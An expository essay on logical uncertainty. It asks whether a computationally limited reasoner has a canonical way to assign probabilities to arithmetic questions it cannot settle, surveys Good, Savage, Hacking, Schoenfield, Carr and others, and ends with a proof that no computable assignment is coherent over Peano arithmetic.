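# Is there a canonical way for a limited reasoner to answer questions it cannot settle?

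## Questions a limited reasoner cannot settle

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts, as opposed to uncertainty about how the world happens to be. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program the computer runs may still be unsure of its output. Perhaps the input came from a coin toss she did not see. She cannot work out how the coin fell by thinking, so she has to look. Or perhaps no input is missing, but the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd, and she has not done the calculation. She then already has all the information that determines the answer, so more thinking can and should change her mind without any new observation.

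People hold beliefs of this second kind all the time and often put numbers on them. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of a very large number N that nobody has tried to divide. A reasonable guess is that N has about a 1 in ln N chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a thousand-digit number, this is roughly 1 in 2,300, even though chance plays no part in whether N is prime. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, calls this kind of uncertainty "deductive uncertainty" and adds that someone who learns only that a remote digit of pi is odd will naturally spread her confidence evenly over 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

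These estimates look sensible, but it is much harder to say why, whether every reasoner should use the same procedure to produce them, and how much the estimates from two equally good procedures could differ. Probability theory is the obvious place to look for answers, but its standard form leaves no room for this kind of uncertainty.

### Why ordinary probability leaves no room

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with everything provable from them. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which cover addition, multiplication and proof by induction. A proof is a finite list of lines in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Checking a proof takes no insight, so a machine can do it.

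Older texts use the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the primes, as their stock example of an unsettled question. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent checking programs accepted the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) says that understanding it will "undoubtedly" be arduous for people.

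A sentence is decidable in a theory if the theory proves it or refutes it, however long the proof. It is independent if the theory does neither. Any question about what a program prints before it stops is decidable in PA, because a full record of the run can be turned line by line into a proof.

Now suppose a reasoner attaches a probability to every sentence. The probabilities are coherent if they obey the probability laws and give 1 to every theorem. In Yuan's formulation, sentences that the theory proves equivalent must get the same probability, and for any two sentences A and B,

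P(B) = P(B and A) + P(B and not A).

If A implies B, then "B and A" is equivalent to A, and the equation becomes

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A).

The last term cannot be negative, so B is at least as probable as A.

That sounds harmless. But let A be "1+1=2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose that the digit is in fact a 7. Then B has a proof, namely the long calculation. A sentence with a proof follows from anything at all, so A implies B. Hence B must be at least as probable as 1+1=2, which is to say certain. If the digit is something else, the same reasoning makes "not a 7" certain and gives B probability 0. One in ten is never allowed. Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience: a coherent reasoner is already sure of every consequence of what it accepts. Had it accepted the axioms on which Alpöge's proof rests, it would have been certain of the Riemann hypothesis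 in 1859, when Riemann wrote it down. (No program can meet the standard for the whole of arithmetic, however long it runs.)

Omniscience rules out doubt about mathematics, and it also rules out learning about mathematics from evidence, as a puzzle posed by the computer engineer Wei Dai in 1999 shows. A universe contains twenty people. Ten of them carry the numbers 0 to 9, one each, and each of the other ten carries the 100!-th digit of pi, where 100! is a number 158 digits long. Someone sees only her own number and has to guess that digit of pi. Dai's intuition was that she should guess her own number, and Yudkowsky (1999) agreed in *Re*, an e-mailed reply. The arithmetic supports this if she starts by giving each digit a probability of 10%. Whatever the digit is, eleven of the twenty people carry it, so seeing that her own number is 4 should raise her probability for 4 from 10% to 55%. A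 coherent reasoner cannot make this update, because it gave 4 a probability of 0 or 1 before it saw any number, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, never changes a probability of 0 or 1.

### Good, Savage and Hacking

Garrabrant and colleagues trace the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good's *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). Good saw that only a logically omniscient reasoner could satisfy both coherence and Bayes' theorem, and he proposed a weaker form of coherence that a limited reasoner might satisfy. He also called degrees of belief that change through thinking alone "dynamic" probabilities.

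L. J. Savage, a major founder of modern decision theory, applied the problem to his own work in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). He imagined a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi. Under the theory, she must act on all the logical implications of what she knows, so she would have to compute the digit even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking". He was inclined to believe that the attempt would end in paradox, though he could not demonstrate it. In 1954 he had voiced a related worry that if calculating is an act one must decide on, then so is deciding whether to calculate, which leads to "fruitless and endless regression".

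Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, finds two complaints mixed together here. The first is about what state of belief to ascribe to someone who knows what pi is but does not know the digit. The second, which Icard considers more pressing, is about when further thinking is worth the effort.

Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same journal issue, with *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He was not much concerned about the effort of deciding how to calculate. A scientist who estimates a quantity by random sampling, because the exact computation would take far too long, may spend ten minutes with a pencil choosing the method and save hours of computer time. Hacking wrote that "the cost of meta-thinking gets rounded off". Icard objects that this holds when there is one layer of planning and it takes little effort, but Hacking's reply does not show that it holds generally. Icard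 follows Good in valuing a calculation exactly as one would value an experiment, by how much it improves the later choice, minus the effort it takes.

Suppose we apply the method to Savage's gambler, whose ticket pays $10 if she names the digit correctly. A blind guess is worth $1 and the computed digit is worth $10, so she should compute it if that costs her less than $9. But the $1 figure assumes that a guess has a one in ten chance of matching the result of a calculation nobody has done. An account of when to think must start from logical probabilities of some kind, which it does not supply. Savage's first complaint is therefore the one that matters for the question of what to believe.

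Hacking argued that the laws of probability should apply to a person only as far as her knowledge of logic reaches. If A implies B, she has to treat B as at least as probable as A only once she knows of the implication. His view rests on a criticism of the Dutch book argument, the usual argument for coherence, according to which a person with incoherent probabilities will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose she sells, for ten cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the remote digit is a 7, and the digit is in fact a 7. She loses ninety cents in every logically possible world, but neither she nor the buyer can tell. It is hard to call her irrational for failing to avoid a loss that nobody could have pointed out to her.

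The criticism seems right, but the resulting rule constrains little. As Garrabrant and colleagues observe, it doesn't determine which probabilities to assign *before* someone finds the proof, which was the original question. A person who is 99% sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 9 breaks none of Hacking's rules as long as her other probabilities are consistent with that one.

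MacFie recounts a remark by Kurt Gödel about the claim that, for every n, at least one non-zero digit lies between the nth and the n²th decimal places of pi. Gödel held that the claim's probability tends to 1 as one verifies it for larger and larger n. George Boolos, commenting on the passage, wondered whether one could sensibly ask for which n the probability passes .999. Gödel's remark sounds plausible, but Boolos's question has no obvious answer. A reasoner's probability could approach 1 quickly or slowly and be consistent with Gödel's remark either way.

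### Proof on a clock

Hacking's rule makes the acceptable beliefs depend on what the reasoner has proved so far. Later writers add a timeline by imagining a deductive process, a slow, mechanical source that produces more theorems each day. A crude one could go through all strings of symbols in order of length, check whether each is a proof, and output the last line of those that are. Every theorem eventually appears, but most appear extremely late. The reasoner reads the output and also assigns probabilities to sentences that have not yet appeared. In Garrabrant and colleagues' account, its task is to outpace deduction by assigning high probability to theorems well before their proofs arrive. Their standard, logical induction, tests these probabilities against bettors who try to profit from them.

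Along with the calendar, we need a measure of what a reasoner can do in the time it has. Computer scientists usually call a computation efficient if its number of steps is at most a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n³. For a reasoner that works day by day, the number of the day replaces the size of the input. The convention is crude, since it counts n^50 steps as efficient even though no machine could complete that many for inputs of ordinary size, but it marks a real difference in growth. For example, the number 10^100 has 101 digits. A procedure that took the cube of that length would finish in about a million steps, while one that counted up to the number would need 10^100.

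Checking a proof is efficient in this sense, measured against the proof's length, but finding one may not be. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently. It was still unsolved when The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* appeared on 28 November 2026. A question is intractable when its answer can be computed in principle, but not in the time the reasoner has.

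### Four test questions

Any proposed standard for a limited reasoner has to cope with sentences that resist an answer for quite different reasons. Four of them cover most of the ground:

1. "The 10^100th decimal digit of pi is a 7."
2. "PA is consistent."
3. "On day n I give this sentence a probability below 0.8."
4. "On day n I give this sentence a probability above 0.5."

**The digit.** PA settles this sentence, because a program that computes pi far enough would reach the digit and stop. But 10^100 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and no known method could reach the digit on any machine that people could build. (Nobody has shown that a shortcut is impossible, so "intractable" here describes the known methods.) Most people put the probability at one in ten, on grounds of symmetry. Proving that pi is normal would add little support for this. Normality means that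 in the long run every digit, and every block of digits of a given length, turns up equally often, which doesn't determine the digit at this one place. Yuan called normality "a wide open problem" in 2016, and it is still unproven. Gottlob Frege, whom MacFie quotes, thought numbers poor ground for inductive reasoning in general, because they lack the uniformity that makes induction reliable elsewhere. Even if Frege is right about numbers, one can still hold that one in ten correctly describes the reasoner's position, since she has nothing that favours one digit over another.

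MacFie points out that if one single-line program prints "yes" and another prints "no", one of them answers the digit question correctly and at once. A standard that rated methods on this question alone would therefore rank a lucky guess first. MacFie concludes that a method can only be rated over a set of questions, such as all questions about digits in remote places. Somebody has to choose that set, and MacFie counts the choice among the sources of subjectivity in such probabilities.

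**Consistency.** A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed how to state "PA is consistent" within arithmetic. He gave each sentence and each proof a code number, so the claim becomes that no whole number is the code of a PA proof of 0=1. His second incompleteness theorem says that if PA is consistent, PA cannot prove this sentence. Nor can PA refute it, provided that what PA proves is true of the ordinary whole numbers, as nearly all mathematicians believe. The sentence is then independent, and a reasoner who watches PA's theorems come out day by day will never see it proved or refuted. If PA did contain a contradiction, the deductive process would eventually find it, so each year without one is a little more reassuring. Adopting stronger axioms does settle the matter, since standard set theory proves that PA is consistent, but then the same doubt arises about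 set theory.

Ordinary probability theory allows uncertainty about independent sentences, which PA can neither prove nor disprove. Yuan explains why through models, the mathematical structures in which all of a theory's axioms hold. PA has many models besides the familiar whole numbers, and coherent probabilities amount to uncertainty about which model is the real one. "PA is consistent" holds in some models and fails in others, so coherence allows it any probability from 0 to 1. Coherence allows no such uncertainty about a digit that a long enough calculation would reveal. Betting has the reverse problem. A bet on the digit has a definite winner, even if the calculation would take longer than anyone will live, but MacFie excludes independent sentences on the ground that a bet on one has no defined outcome.

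**The liar-type sentence.** The last two questions contain the phrase "this sentence". Arithmetic has no such phrase, but a sentence of PA can describe other sentences through their code numbers. If the reasoner follows a definite program, a sentence of PA can also describe the program's output, for example that on day n it gives the sentence with code k a probability below 0.8. For every property of sentences that PA can express, there is a sentence G for which PA proves "G is true if and only if G has that property". This is Gödel's diagonal lemma. Its method is similar to the way a computer program can print its own text. The program applies a recipe to the recipe's own description, so it doesn't need to contain a complete copy of itself. Applying the lemma to the property "on day n the reasoner gives it a probability below 0.8" gives the third test question.

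The sentence is true exactly when the reasoner gives it a probability below 0.8 on day n. If the reasoner answers 0.3, the sentence is true and 0.3 was far too low. If it answers 0.95, the sentence is false and 0.95 was far too high. An answer of exactly 0.8 also makes the sentence false. The reasoner would want to revise any number it gave on day n. Yet the sentence is not independent of PA, and settling it need not take a long computation, since on day n+1 the reasoner can look up its answer from the day before and know for certain whether the sentence is true.

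**The truth-teller sentence.** This sentence is true if and only if the reasoner gives it a probability above 0.5 on day n. Giving it probability 1 makes it true and giving it 0 makes it false, so either answer is correct. Similarly, a bank may survive if its depositors expect it to survive and fail if they expect it to fail, but an outsider could inspect the bank's assets for a clue to which will happen. The truth of the truth-teller sentence depends only on the probability the reasoner gives it. Two reasoners with the same axioms and computing time could therefore give their respective truth-teller sentences 0 and 1 without either making a mistake.

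## What would make a procedure canonical

A canonical procedure is a way of forming beliefs that any reasoner has good reason to adopt and that leaves no arbitrary choices. A procedure is a rule P that gives every sentence s a probability Pₙ(s) on each day n. A standard is a condition that a procedure either meets or fails, and the acceptable procedures are the ones that meet it. Anyone who proposes a standard as canonical has to explain why everyone should accept it and how far it narrows down the answers.

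A standard can single out one procedure without giving anyone a reason to use it. For example, the standard "give every sentence probability 0.5 forever" leaves no room for disagreement, because only one procedure meets it, but nobody has any reason to adopt it.

### Four grades of agreement

Standards can differ greatly in how much they narrow down the answers. The grades below run roughly from strict to loose, and P and Q are any two acceptable procedures.

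- (a) Unique answers: Pₙ(s) = Qₙ(s) for every sentence and every day.
- (b) Bounded disagreement: there is a constant c above zero such that Pₙ(s) ≥ c·Qₙ(s) and Qₙ(s) ≥ c·Pₙ(s). The constant may depend on P and Q, but not on the sentence or the day.
- (c) Eventual agreement: for every sentence that the theory proves or refutes, the gap between Pₙ(s) and Qₙ(s) shrinks to zero as n grows.
- (d) Shared standard: P and Q meet the same standard, and nothing follows about how close their answers are.

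Bounded disagreement uses ratios because the difference between two probabilities is already bounded by 1. Each procedure must dominate the other, meaning that it gives every sentence at least a fixed positive fraction c of the probability the other gives it. This fraction can be tiny. If c = 1/1000, one procedure may give a sentence probability 0.9 while the other gives it 0.0009, but neither may give it 0 unless both do. Bounded disagreement alone does not guarantee eventual agreement, since two procedures could stay at 0.9 and 0.5 forever. It does if both procedures also become certain of whatever the theory settles.

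The liar-type and truth-teller sentences contain the word "I", so each reasoner evaluates a different sentence. In those rows, the table compares the reasoners' answers about their own sentences.

| Test question | Unique answers | Bounded disagreement | Eventual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10^100th digit of pi is a 7 | Same number from everyone on the same day | 0.1 and 0.2 can coexist, 0.1 and 0 cannot | Agreement once a proof arrives, no demand before |
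| PA is consistent | Same number, although PA never settles the matter | Nobody may give 0 unless everybody does | No demand, since PA neither proves nor refutes it |
| Liar-type sentence | Same number, although anyone who gives it would want to revise it | 0.3 and 0.95 can coexist | Each learns the truth about its own sentence on day n+1, and the two truths may differ |
| Truth-teller sentence | Same number from everyone | 0.001 and 0.999 can coexist, 0 and 1 cannot | As for the liar-type sentence |

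The table has no column for a shared standard because such a standard requires only that each answer pass its test. In the eventual agreement column, the entry for consistency depends on what counts as having an answer. Someone who thinks "PA is consistent" is true or false of the ordinary whole numbers, whatever PA proves, would want every acceptable procedure to approach certainty in the same answer.

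Eventual agreement is a weak requirement. Imagine a reasoner that is 99% sure that each digit of pi it hasn't seen is a 9, and that corrects itself whenever a proof arrives. Another does the same with 4. The two eventually agree about every digit, but they will disagree about the 10^100th for longer than anyone will be alive. A useful standard has to constrain the answers reasoners give before the proofs arrive.

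### The example of computability

In the 1930s logicians faced a similar question about whether there is one correct account of what a person can calculate by following rules. Alonzo Church's lambda calculus builds functions by substituting expressions into one another. The general recursive functions are those whose values can be derived from a system of equations. Alan Turing described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to a finite table of instructions. When Church proposed that the lambda calculus captures everything calculable, Kurt Gödel doubted it and suggested general recursiveness as a better candidate. Stephen Kleene then proved that the two define the same functions, and Turing's machines turned out to compute exactly those functions too.

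In a 1946 lecture at Princeton, quoted by Kennedy (2013) in *Formalism Freeness*, Gödel said that with computability logicians had found an absolute definition of an epistemological notion, "one not depending on the formalism chosen". What one can prove, by contrast, depends on the axioms one starts from. Gödel asked for Turing's analysis to be extended to provability and definability. *On formalism freeness* (Kennedy 2013) takes up the request for definability. For provability, according to Kennedy (2021), in *Semantic content, the Incompleteness Theorems, and Gödel's reception of Turing's model*, the request led to Gödel's programme for large cardinals, a search for stronger axioms about infinite sets. So one cannot assume that the success with computability will be repeated for other notions.

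Probabilities are real numbers, and getting definitions of computability to agree took more work there. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* describes computable analysis, a branch of mathematics in which a real number is computable if some program, given n, produces a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of it. Replacing 2⁻ⁿ with any other computable rate gives the same numbers. Rival schools started from different definitions, all of which proved either equivalent or inadequate to their purpose. But the definitions agree only for suitable ways of writing numbers, which mathematicians had to characterise first. For example, no program that reads and writes ordinary decimals can triple every number. Given 0.3333…, it has to decide whether its output starts with 0 or 1. A later 2 would make 0 the right start and a later 4 would make it 1, but neither may ever come. A program that works with approximating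 fractions can output 1 and be close enough in either case.

A similar coincidence for bounded belief would require two or more standards that rest on different ideas, such as one about betting losses and one about average error. At least one program would have to meet each standard, and someone would have to prove that every procedure that meets any one of the standards meets them all. We call these requirements the coincidence test.

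Passing this test would be good evidence for a canonical standard, but it would not show that the standard determines the answers. Two standards could accept exactly the same procedures even if those procedures gave very different answers about the digit. Similarly, the definitions from the 1930s agree about which functions a machine can compute without singling out one that every machine *should* compute. Showing that the answers agree would require a second theorem that compares the probabilities themselves, question by question. Agreement between definitions is also only part of the case for computability. Gödel thought that Turing's analysis of calculation gave the notion its foundation, and a standard for belief would need a comparable argument that it captures good reasoning.

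The definitions of computability from the 1930s coincide only if we ignore running time, which is a further difficulty. To check whether a string of n symbols reads the same backwards, a Turing machine with one tape needs on the order of n² steps, while one with two tapes needs about n. Both count as efficient under the usual definition, which allows any polynomial running time, but the difference still affects what a reasoner can know by a given deadline.

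### One rational belief or several

Philosophers who discuss how much agreement rationality requires have mostly had ordinary evidence in mind. *Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) defines uniqueness as the claim that, for any body of evidence and any proposition, only one attitude is consistent with being rational and having that evidence. The attitude may be belief, suspended judgement or a particular degree of confidence. Permissivism is the view that sometimes more than one attitude is rational. Uniqueness amounts to unique answers with rationality as the standard, while permissivism is compatible with any of the weaker grades.

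Permissivists start from examples. Palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and Gideon Rosen finds it hard to believe that everyone on one side is irrational. Alvin Goldman points out that two people rarely share all their evidence, so each might be giving the only rational response to her own. Schoenfield answers that the relevant evidence comes from books and papers that specialists do share, and that their differing personal experiences, such as their childhoods, have no bearing on dinosaurs. This reply is even easier to make in logic, since two reasoners can work from the same axioms and the same list of theorems.

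Uniqueness also implies that seeing some exact number of black ravens is enough to make it rational to believe that all ravens are black. Schoenfield doubts that any general principle of reasoning could set that number at, say, 28. Boolos's question about Gödel's claim on the digits of pi raised the same difficulty.

Roger White's case against permissivism (2005) turns on a choice between evidence and pills. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

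1. Sally's evidence permits her to believe p and also permits her to believe not-p, and she knows this.
2. One pill would make her believe p and another would make her believe not-p. If she takes one at random, she ends up with a belief that her evidence permits.
3. If she weighs the evidence, she also ends up with a belief that it permits.
4. If both methods are equally rational, they are equally likely to lead her to the truth.
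5. So if all she wants is the truth, she may as well take a pill.

The conclusion is absurd, so White rejects the first step.

Schoenfield rejects the fourth. On this version of permissivism, what it is rational for Sally to believe depends on her epistemic standards, meaning the way she forms beliefs from evidence, which she thinks leads to the truth. Other people may have different standards that are just as rational. A pill that changes only her belief may leave her with one that conflicts with her standards. A pill that also changes her standards would give her ones she now considers less reliable. In both cases, she thinks she is more likely to reach the truth by looking at the evidence.

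One can then ask why Sally trusts her standards more than the alternatives. Schoenfield concedes that she has no reason independent of those standards, but adds that a believer in uniqueness also has no independent reason to think her own standards are the uniquely rational ones. Ye (2019) reports the usual rejoinder that this only moves the arbitrariness from beliefs to standards. Simpson, in *Permissivism and the arbitrariness objection*, argues that Schoenfield's reply fails as it stands but that a different appeal to standards can succeed. Even Balin (2022), in *A Defense of Impermissivism*, grants that permissivism based on standards does not appear to face the arbitrariness objection, and examines its structure instead.

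Schoenfield's reply seems good enough for Sally, who already has standards and has to reason with them. It is little help to someone who is still choosing a procedure. Schoenfield allows that the pill and the evidence may look equally good "from some neutral standpoint", and a canonical procedure is one we could recommend from that standpoint. So permissivism can be true, and Sally's belief can be rational, even if no procedure is canonical for people who don't share a standard.

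White's argument also does not work for the truth-teller sentence. Suppose a programmer tosses a coin to choose between a program that gives its own truth-teller sentence probability 0 and one that gives it probability 1. The program will be right whichever way the coin lands, so choosing at random is as good a way to reach the truth as any amount of thought.

### Whether computing limits add differences of their own

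This dispute doesn't arise about the digit of pi for reasoners with unlimited computing power. Coherence forces them all to the same answer, 0 or 1, even if they could rationally disagree about dinosaurs. So if two rational reasoners can differ about the digit, it must be because of their limits.

One way they can differ is by working on different things. Icard quotes Turing's 1950 observation that a logical system permits a very large number of steps at each stage, and that the choice among them makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", not between a sound and a fallacious one. Suppose two reasoners accept the same axioms and can each take a million steps. If one uses them to factor large numbers and the other to compute pi, they will end up knowing different theorems, though neither will have made a mistake.

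A defender of uniqueness can reply, much as Goldman did, that the results of calculations are evidence, so these two reasoners no longer have the same evidence. This reply preserves uniqueness but doesn't settle which calculations a reasoner should do. Stipulating a common deductive process, which gives every reasoner the same theorems on the same day, removes this source of difference. The reasoners must still decide what to conclude from those theorems in the time they have.

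Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, argues that convention largely decides which procedure a limited reasoner should follow. Carr compares the rules of rationality to those of a library. Borrowers ought to return books on time, and those who don't ought to pay a fine. Likewise, people ought to be logically omniscient, and those who can't be fall under back-up rules. Carr calls a norm robust if it depends neither on convention nor on which limitations a speaker has in mind, and argues that only the ideal norms are robust.

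The argument from convention starts from a view Carr adopts, that people call beliefs rational or irrational to encourage one another to use reliable rules, so that they can trust what others tell them. No one can use every valid rule of inference, so each person has to rely on a small set. Many sets are equally small and equally powerful, and wanting true beliefs is no reason to prefer one of them over another. But people learn more from each other if they use the same set, so they settle on one by convention, as drivers settle on a side of the road.

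Carr illustrates this with "Fictional Lagrange", a variant of an example that Sinan Dogramaci has discussed. A man goes straight from the axioms of PA to Lagrange's theorem, that every whole number is the sum of four squares. His inference is valid, yet most people would call it a lucky guess. Carr's explanation is that the shared set of rules doesn't include the one he used. Carr also finds no principled line between limits that excuse people and limits that don't. We excuse a slow thinker for missing a theorem but not a driver for overrating his skill, even though overrating oneself is very common.

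If Carr is right, a limited reasoner has no canonical procedure, and the only robust answer about the digit is one it has no way to find. But a tie between sets of rules matters only if the tied sets give different answers. Textbooks present elementary logic with different axioms and rules, and the choice between them is conventional, but all of them yield the same theorems. A deadline can still lead reasoners using different systems to different answers, because a theorem that takes ten lines to prove in one system may take a thousand in another. Ties of this kind can prevent agreement by the deadline, but not eventual agreement.

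Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, defends norms that take a reasoner's limits as given. Such norms need not rest on convention. For example, a norm could require each person to reason in whatever way best promotes the accuracy of her own beliefs, regardless of what others do. Thorstad proposes that the limits that count are those of the reasoner's cognitive architecture, the features of a mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. These include the capacity of her working memory but not the beliefs she currently holds there. Slow processing therefore reduces what rationality requires of her, but an inflated opinion of her driving does not, because she could form a more accurate one with the same architecture.

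This answers Carr's challenge to draw a principled line, but it yields no single procedure for everyone. Thorstad accepts that what is rational for someone depends on her abilities and on the time and effort it takes to use them. A reasoner with a billion steps a day may have to give a different answer from one with a million. Even two identical machines might give different answers if two methods tied for the most reliable they could run. Reliability also depends on the problems. Thorstad holds that one should judge a method by how it does across similar problems, because success in a single case is largely luck. For digits of pi, somebody has to decide which problems are similar, and MacFie pointed out that this choice is subjective.

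*Computable Bayesian Epistemology* takes a position between Thorstad's and Carr's. Lopez-Wild objects that Thorstad must answer almost any question about norms with "it depends on your abilities", and that Carr's ideal makes a careful planner and a reader of tea leaves equally irrational. Lopez-Wild instead keeps the rules of probability but allows only beliefs that a Turing machine could compute, given as much time and memory as it needs. This limit is the same for every real reasoner. Real reasoners have no duty to satisfy a norm that no program can satisfy even in principle.

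Lopez-Wild applies this to a lottery that Bruno de Finetti wanted to allow, in which every whole number has the same chance of winning. Each ticket must then have probability 0, even though some ticket is certain to win. Such probabilities add up correctly for any finite number of tickets but not for all of them together. Lopez-Wild proves that no program can compute them. Suppose a machine reads a list of the tickets in a set and must estimate the set's chance of winning to within a quarter. The list begins 1, 2, 3, and so on. Because the set might contain every number, and so be certain to win, the machine must eventually give an estimate of at least 3/4. But it will have read only finitely many tickets by then, and if the set contains no others, its chance of winning is 0 and the estimate is wrong.

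The proof depends on the machine receiving the set piece by piece. If we consider only sets that are finite or that omit finitely many numbers, and label each one with its kind, a program can read the label and print 0 or 1. A reasoner receives each sentence whole, as a finite string, so the result doesn't carry over directly to beliefs about sentences.

If we ignore limits on time and memory, the ideal answer for the digit of pi is again 0 or 1. The proposal is more useful for arithmetic as a whole. No program can be coherent about all of arithmetic, so by Lopez-Wild's principle real reasoners have no obligation to be, and we need a weaker norm that some program can meet.

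## Why no computable procedure can be fully coherent about arithmetic

Inductive logic tries to measure how far evidence supports a hypothesis by attaching probabilities to the sentences of a formal language. For coin tosses and coloured balls, this is little more than elementary probability theory. From 1956 onwards, the philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted inductive logic to go further, with a language rich enough to express the hypotheses of science and probabilities that a reasoner can obtain (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, 2026). He thought of an inductive logic as the design for a "learning machine", a computer that finds regularities in data and extends them to new cases.

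Mercier and colleagues take the first demand to mean that the language must include at least arithmetic. They take the second to mean that the probabilities should ideally be computable, so that a single program can approximate the probability of any sentence to any desired accuracy. No assignment can meet both demands and also be coherent over PA, even if the program has as much time and memory as it needs.

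### From probabilities to a program that answers everything

Suppose a computable assignment P is coherent over PA. We can then use P to build a program that accepts or rejects every sentence of arithmetic without contradicting itself or PA.

1. List all the sentences of arithmetic in a fixed order, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. The program goes down the list and accepts either each sentence or its negation. Let Cₙ be the conjunction of everything it has accepted after n steps, and let C₀ be "0=0", which has probability 1.
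2. At step n the program estimates the conditional probability of sₙ given Cₙ₋₁, which is P(Cₙ₋₁ and sₙ) / P(Cₙ₋₁), to within 1/4.
3. If the estimate is 1/2 or more, the program accepts sₙ, whose true conditional probability is then at least 1/4. If the estimate is below 1/2, the true value for sₙ is below 3/4, so the program accepts "not sₙ", which has more than 1/4.
4. In both cases P(Cₙ) is at least a quarter of P(Cₙ₋₁). After n steps it is at least 1/4ⁿ, which is tiny but never 0, so the division at the next step is always possible.
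5. The accepted sentences are consistent with PA. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, so PA would refute some Cₙ, and coherence would give that Cₙ probability 0.
6. The accepted sentences include every theorem of PA, because a theorem has conditional probability 1 and its estimate is therefore at least 3/4.

A program cannot always find out which side is more probable, so it cannot use the simpler rule of accepting that side. If both sides have probability exactly 1/2, no approximation, however close, will show that they are equal, and the program will compute forever. If the estimate only has to be within a quarter of the true probability, the program can always stop. When P gives "PA is consistent" a conditional probability of 0.3, such an estimate may fall on either side of 1/2, so the program may accept either the sentence or its negation, and both choices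 are safe.

The result is a consistent extension of PA that is complete, meaning that it settles every sentence, together with a program D that decides which sentences belong to it. No such program exists. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G for which PA proves that G is true if and only if D rejects G. Suppose D accepts G. Its run on G is a finite calculation, so PA proves that D does not reject G, and hence proves "not G". D accepts every theorem, so it accepts both G and "not G", which contradicts step 5. Suppose instead that D rejects G. Then PA proves that D rejects G, and hence proves G, so D must also accept G, which is a contradiction. Since D cannot exist, neither can P.

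G closely resembles the liar-type sentence, but it refers to rejection instead of a low probability. The same proof works for any consistent theory that contains PA and whose axioms a program can list, so stronger axioms do not help.

Mercier and colleagues prove the theorem in much the same way. The impossibility comes from combining certainty about theorems with the rule that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Certainty about theorems is possible without that rule, because a program can give *every* sentence probability 1 without recognising which ones are theorems. The shorter explanation in the paper's conclusion leaves out the rule and says only that an assignment giving 1 to every theorem must have some means of recognising theorems, which no program can do.

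That rule also excludes a program that only prints rising lower bounds approaching each probability, such as "at least 0.2" and later "at least 0.25". A lower bound of 0.7 for "not s" is an upper bound of 0.3 for s. Running the program on both sentences would therefore give upper and lower bounds that approach the probability of s, which would make P computable.

### Probabilities that match the truth

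A stricter standard than coherence requires probabilities to match the truth about the ordinary whole numbers, even for statements that PA can neither prove nor disprove. Gaifman and Snir (1982) developed a system that meets this standard in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, although they were mainly interested in uncertainty about the physical world.

They add empirical symbols to the language of arithmetic. For example, B(n) might mean that the nth raven is black. They then consider only models whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The same arithmetic sentences are true in all of these models, which differ only in which ravens are black. Mercier and colleagues restate the three axioms as follows.

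- **G1.** A sentence that holds in all these models has probability 1.
- **G2.** If A and B are never true together in any of these models, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).
- **G3.** The probability that some number has a given property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of 0, 1, …, n has it.

The third axiom is called the Gaifman condition. Under its counterpart for "all", the probability that every number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that 0, 1, …, n all have it.

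Under these axioms, every true sentence of pure arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. This gives unique answers about the digit of pi and the consistency of PA, and the fact that they are true is a good reason to give them. But no program can compute these probabilities, because they are coherent over PA and no computable probabilities are.

We could instead require only that an assignment be arithmetically definable, meaning that some formula of arithmetic picks out its values, even if no program can compute them. This requirement is much weaker than computability. For instance, a formula can define which programs eventually stop, although Turing showed that no program can decide this in every case.

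No formula of arithmetic can even define P, because of Alfred Tarski's theorem that no such formula defines arithmetical truth. Suppose a formula did define P. By the diagonal lemma, there would then be a sentence H that is true if and only if P(H) is below 1. If H is true, G1 gives it probability 1, so H is false. If H is false, its probability is 0, which is below 1, so H is true.

Gaifman and Snir knew about this problem. They addressed it by calling an assignment definable if a formula defines its values for the simplest empirical sentences, such as "raven 3 is black and raven 7 is not". Those values determine all the others through G3. Mercier and colleagues object that this removes the reason for including arithmetic in the language, because the definition no longer covers the sentences that need arithmetic. The objection is even stronger for logical uncertainty, where the sentences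 in question contain no empirical terms.

### What Mercier and colleagues change

Removing the Gaifman condition (G3), which Mercier and colleagues blame for the impossibility, would change nothing, because G1 and G2 already imply it when every model has the same domain. If 0, 1, 2 and so on are the only numbers, "some number has the property" means the same as "0 has it, or 1 has it, or 2 has it", continued forever, so its probability must be the limit of the probabilities of the finite versions.

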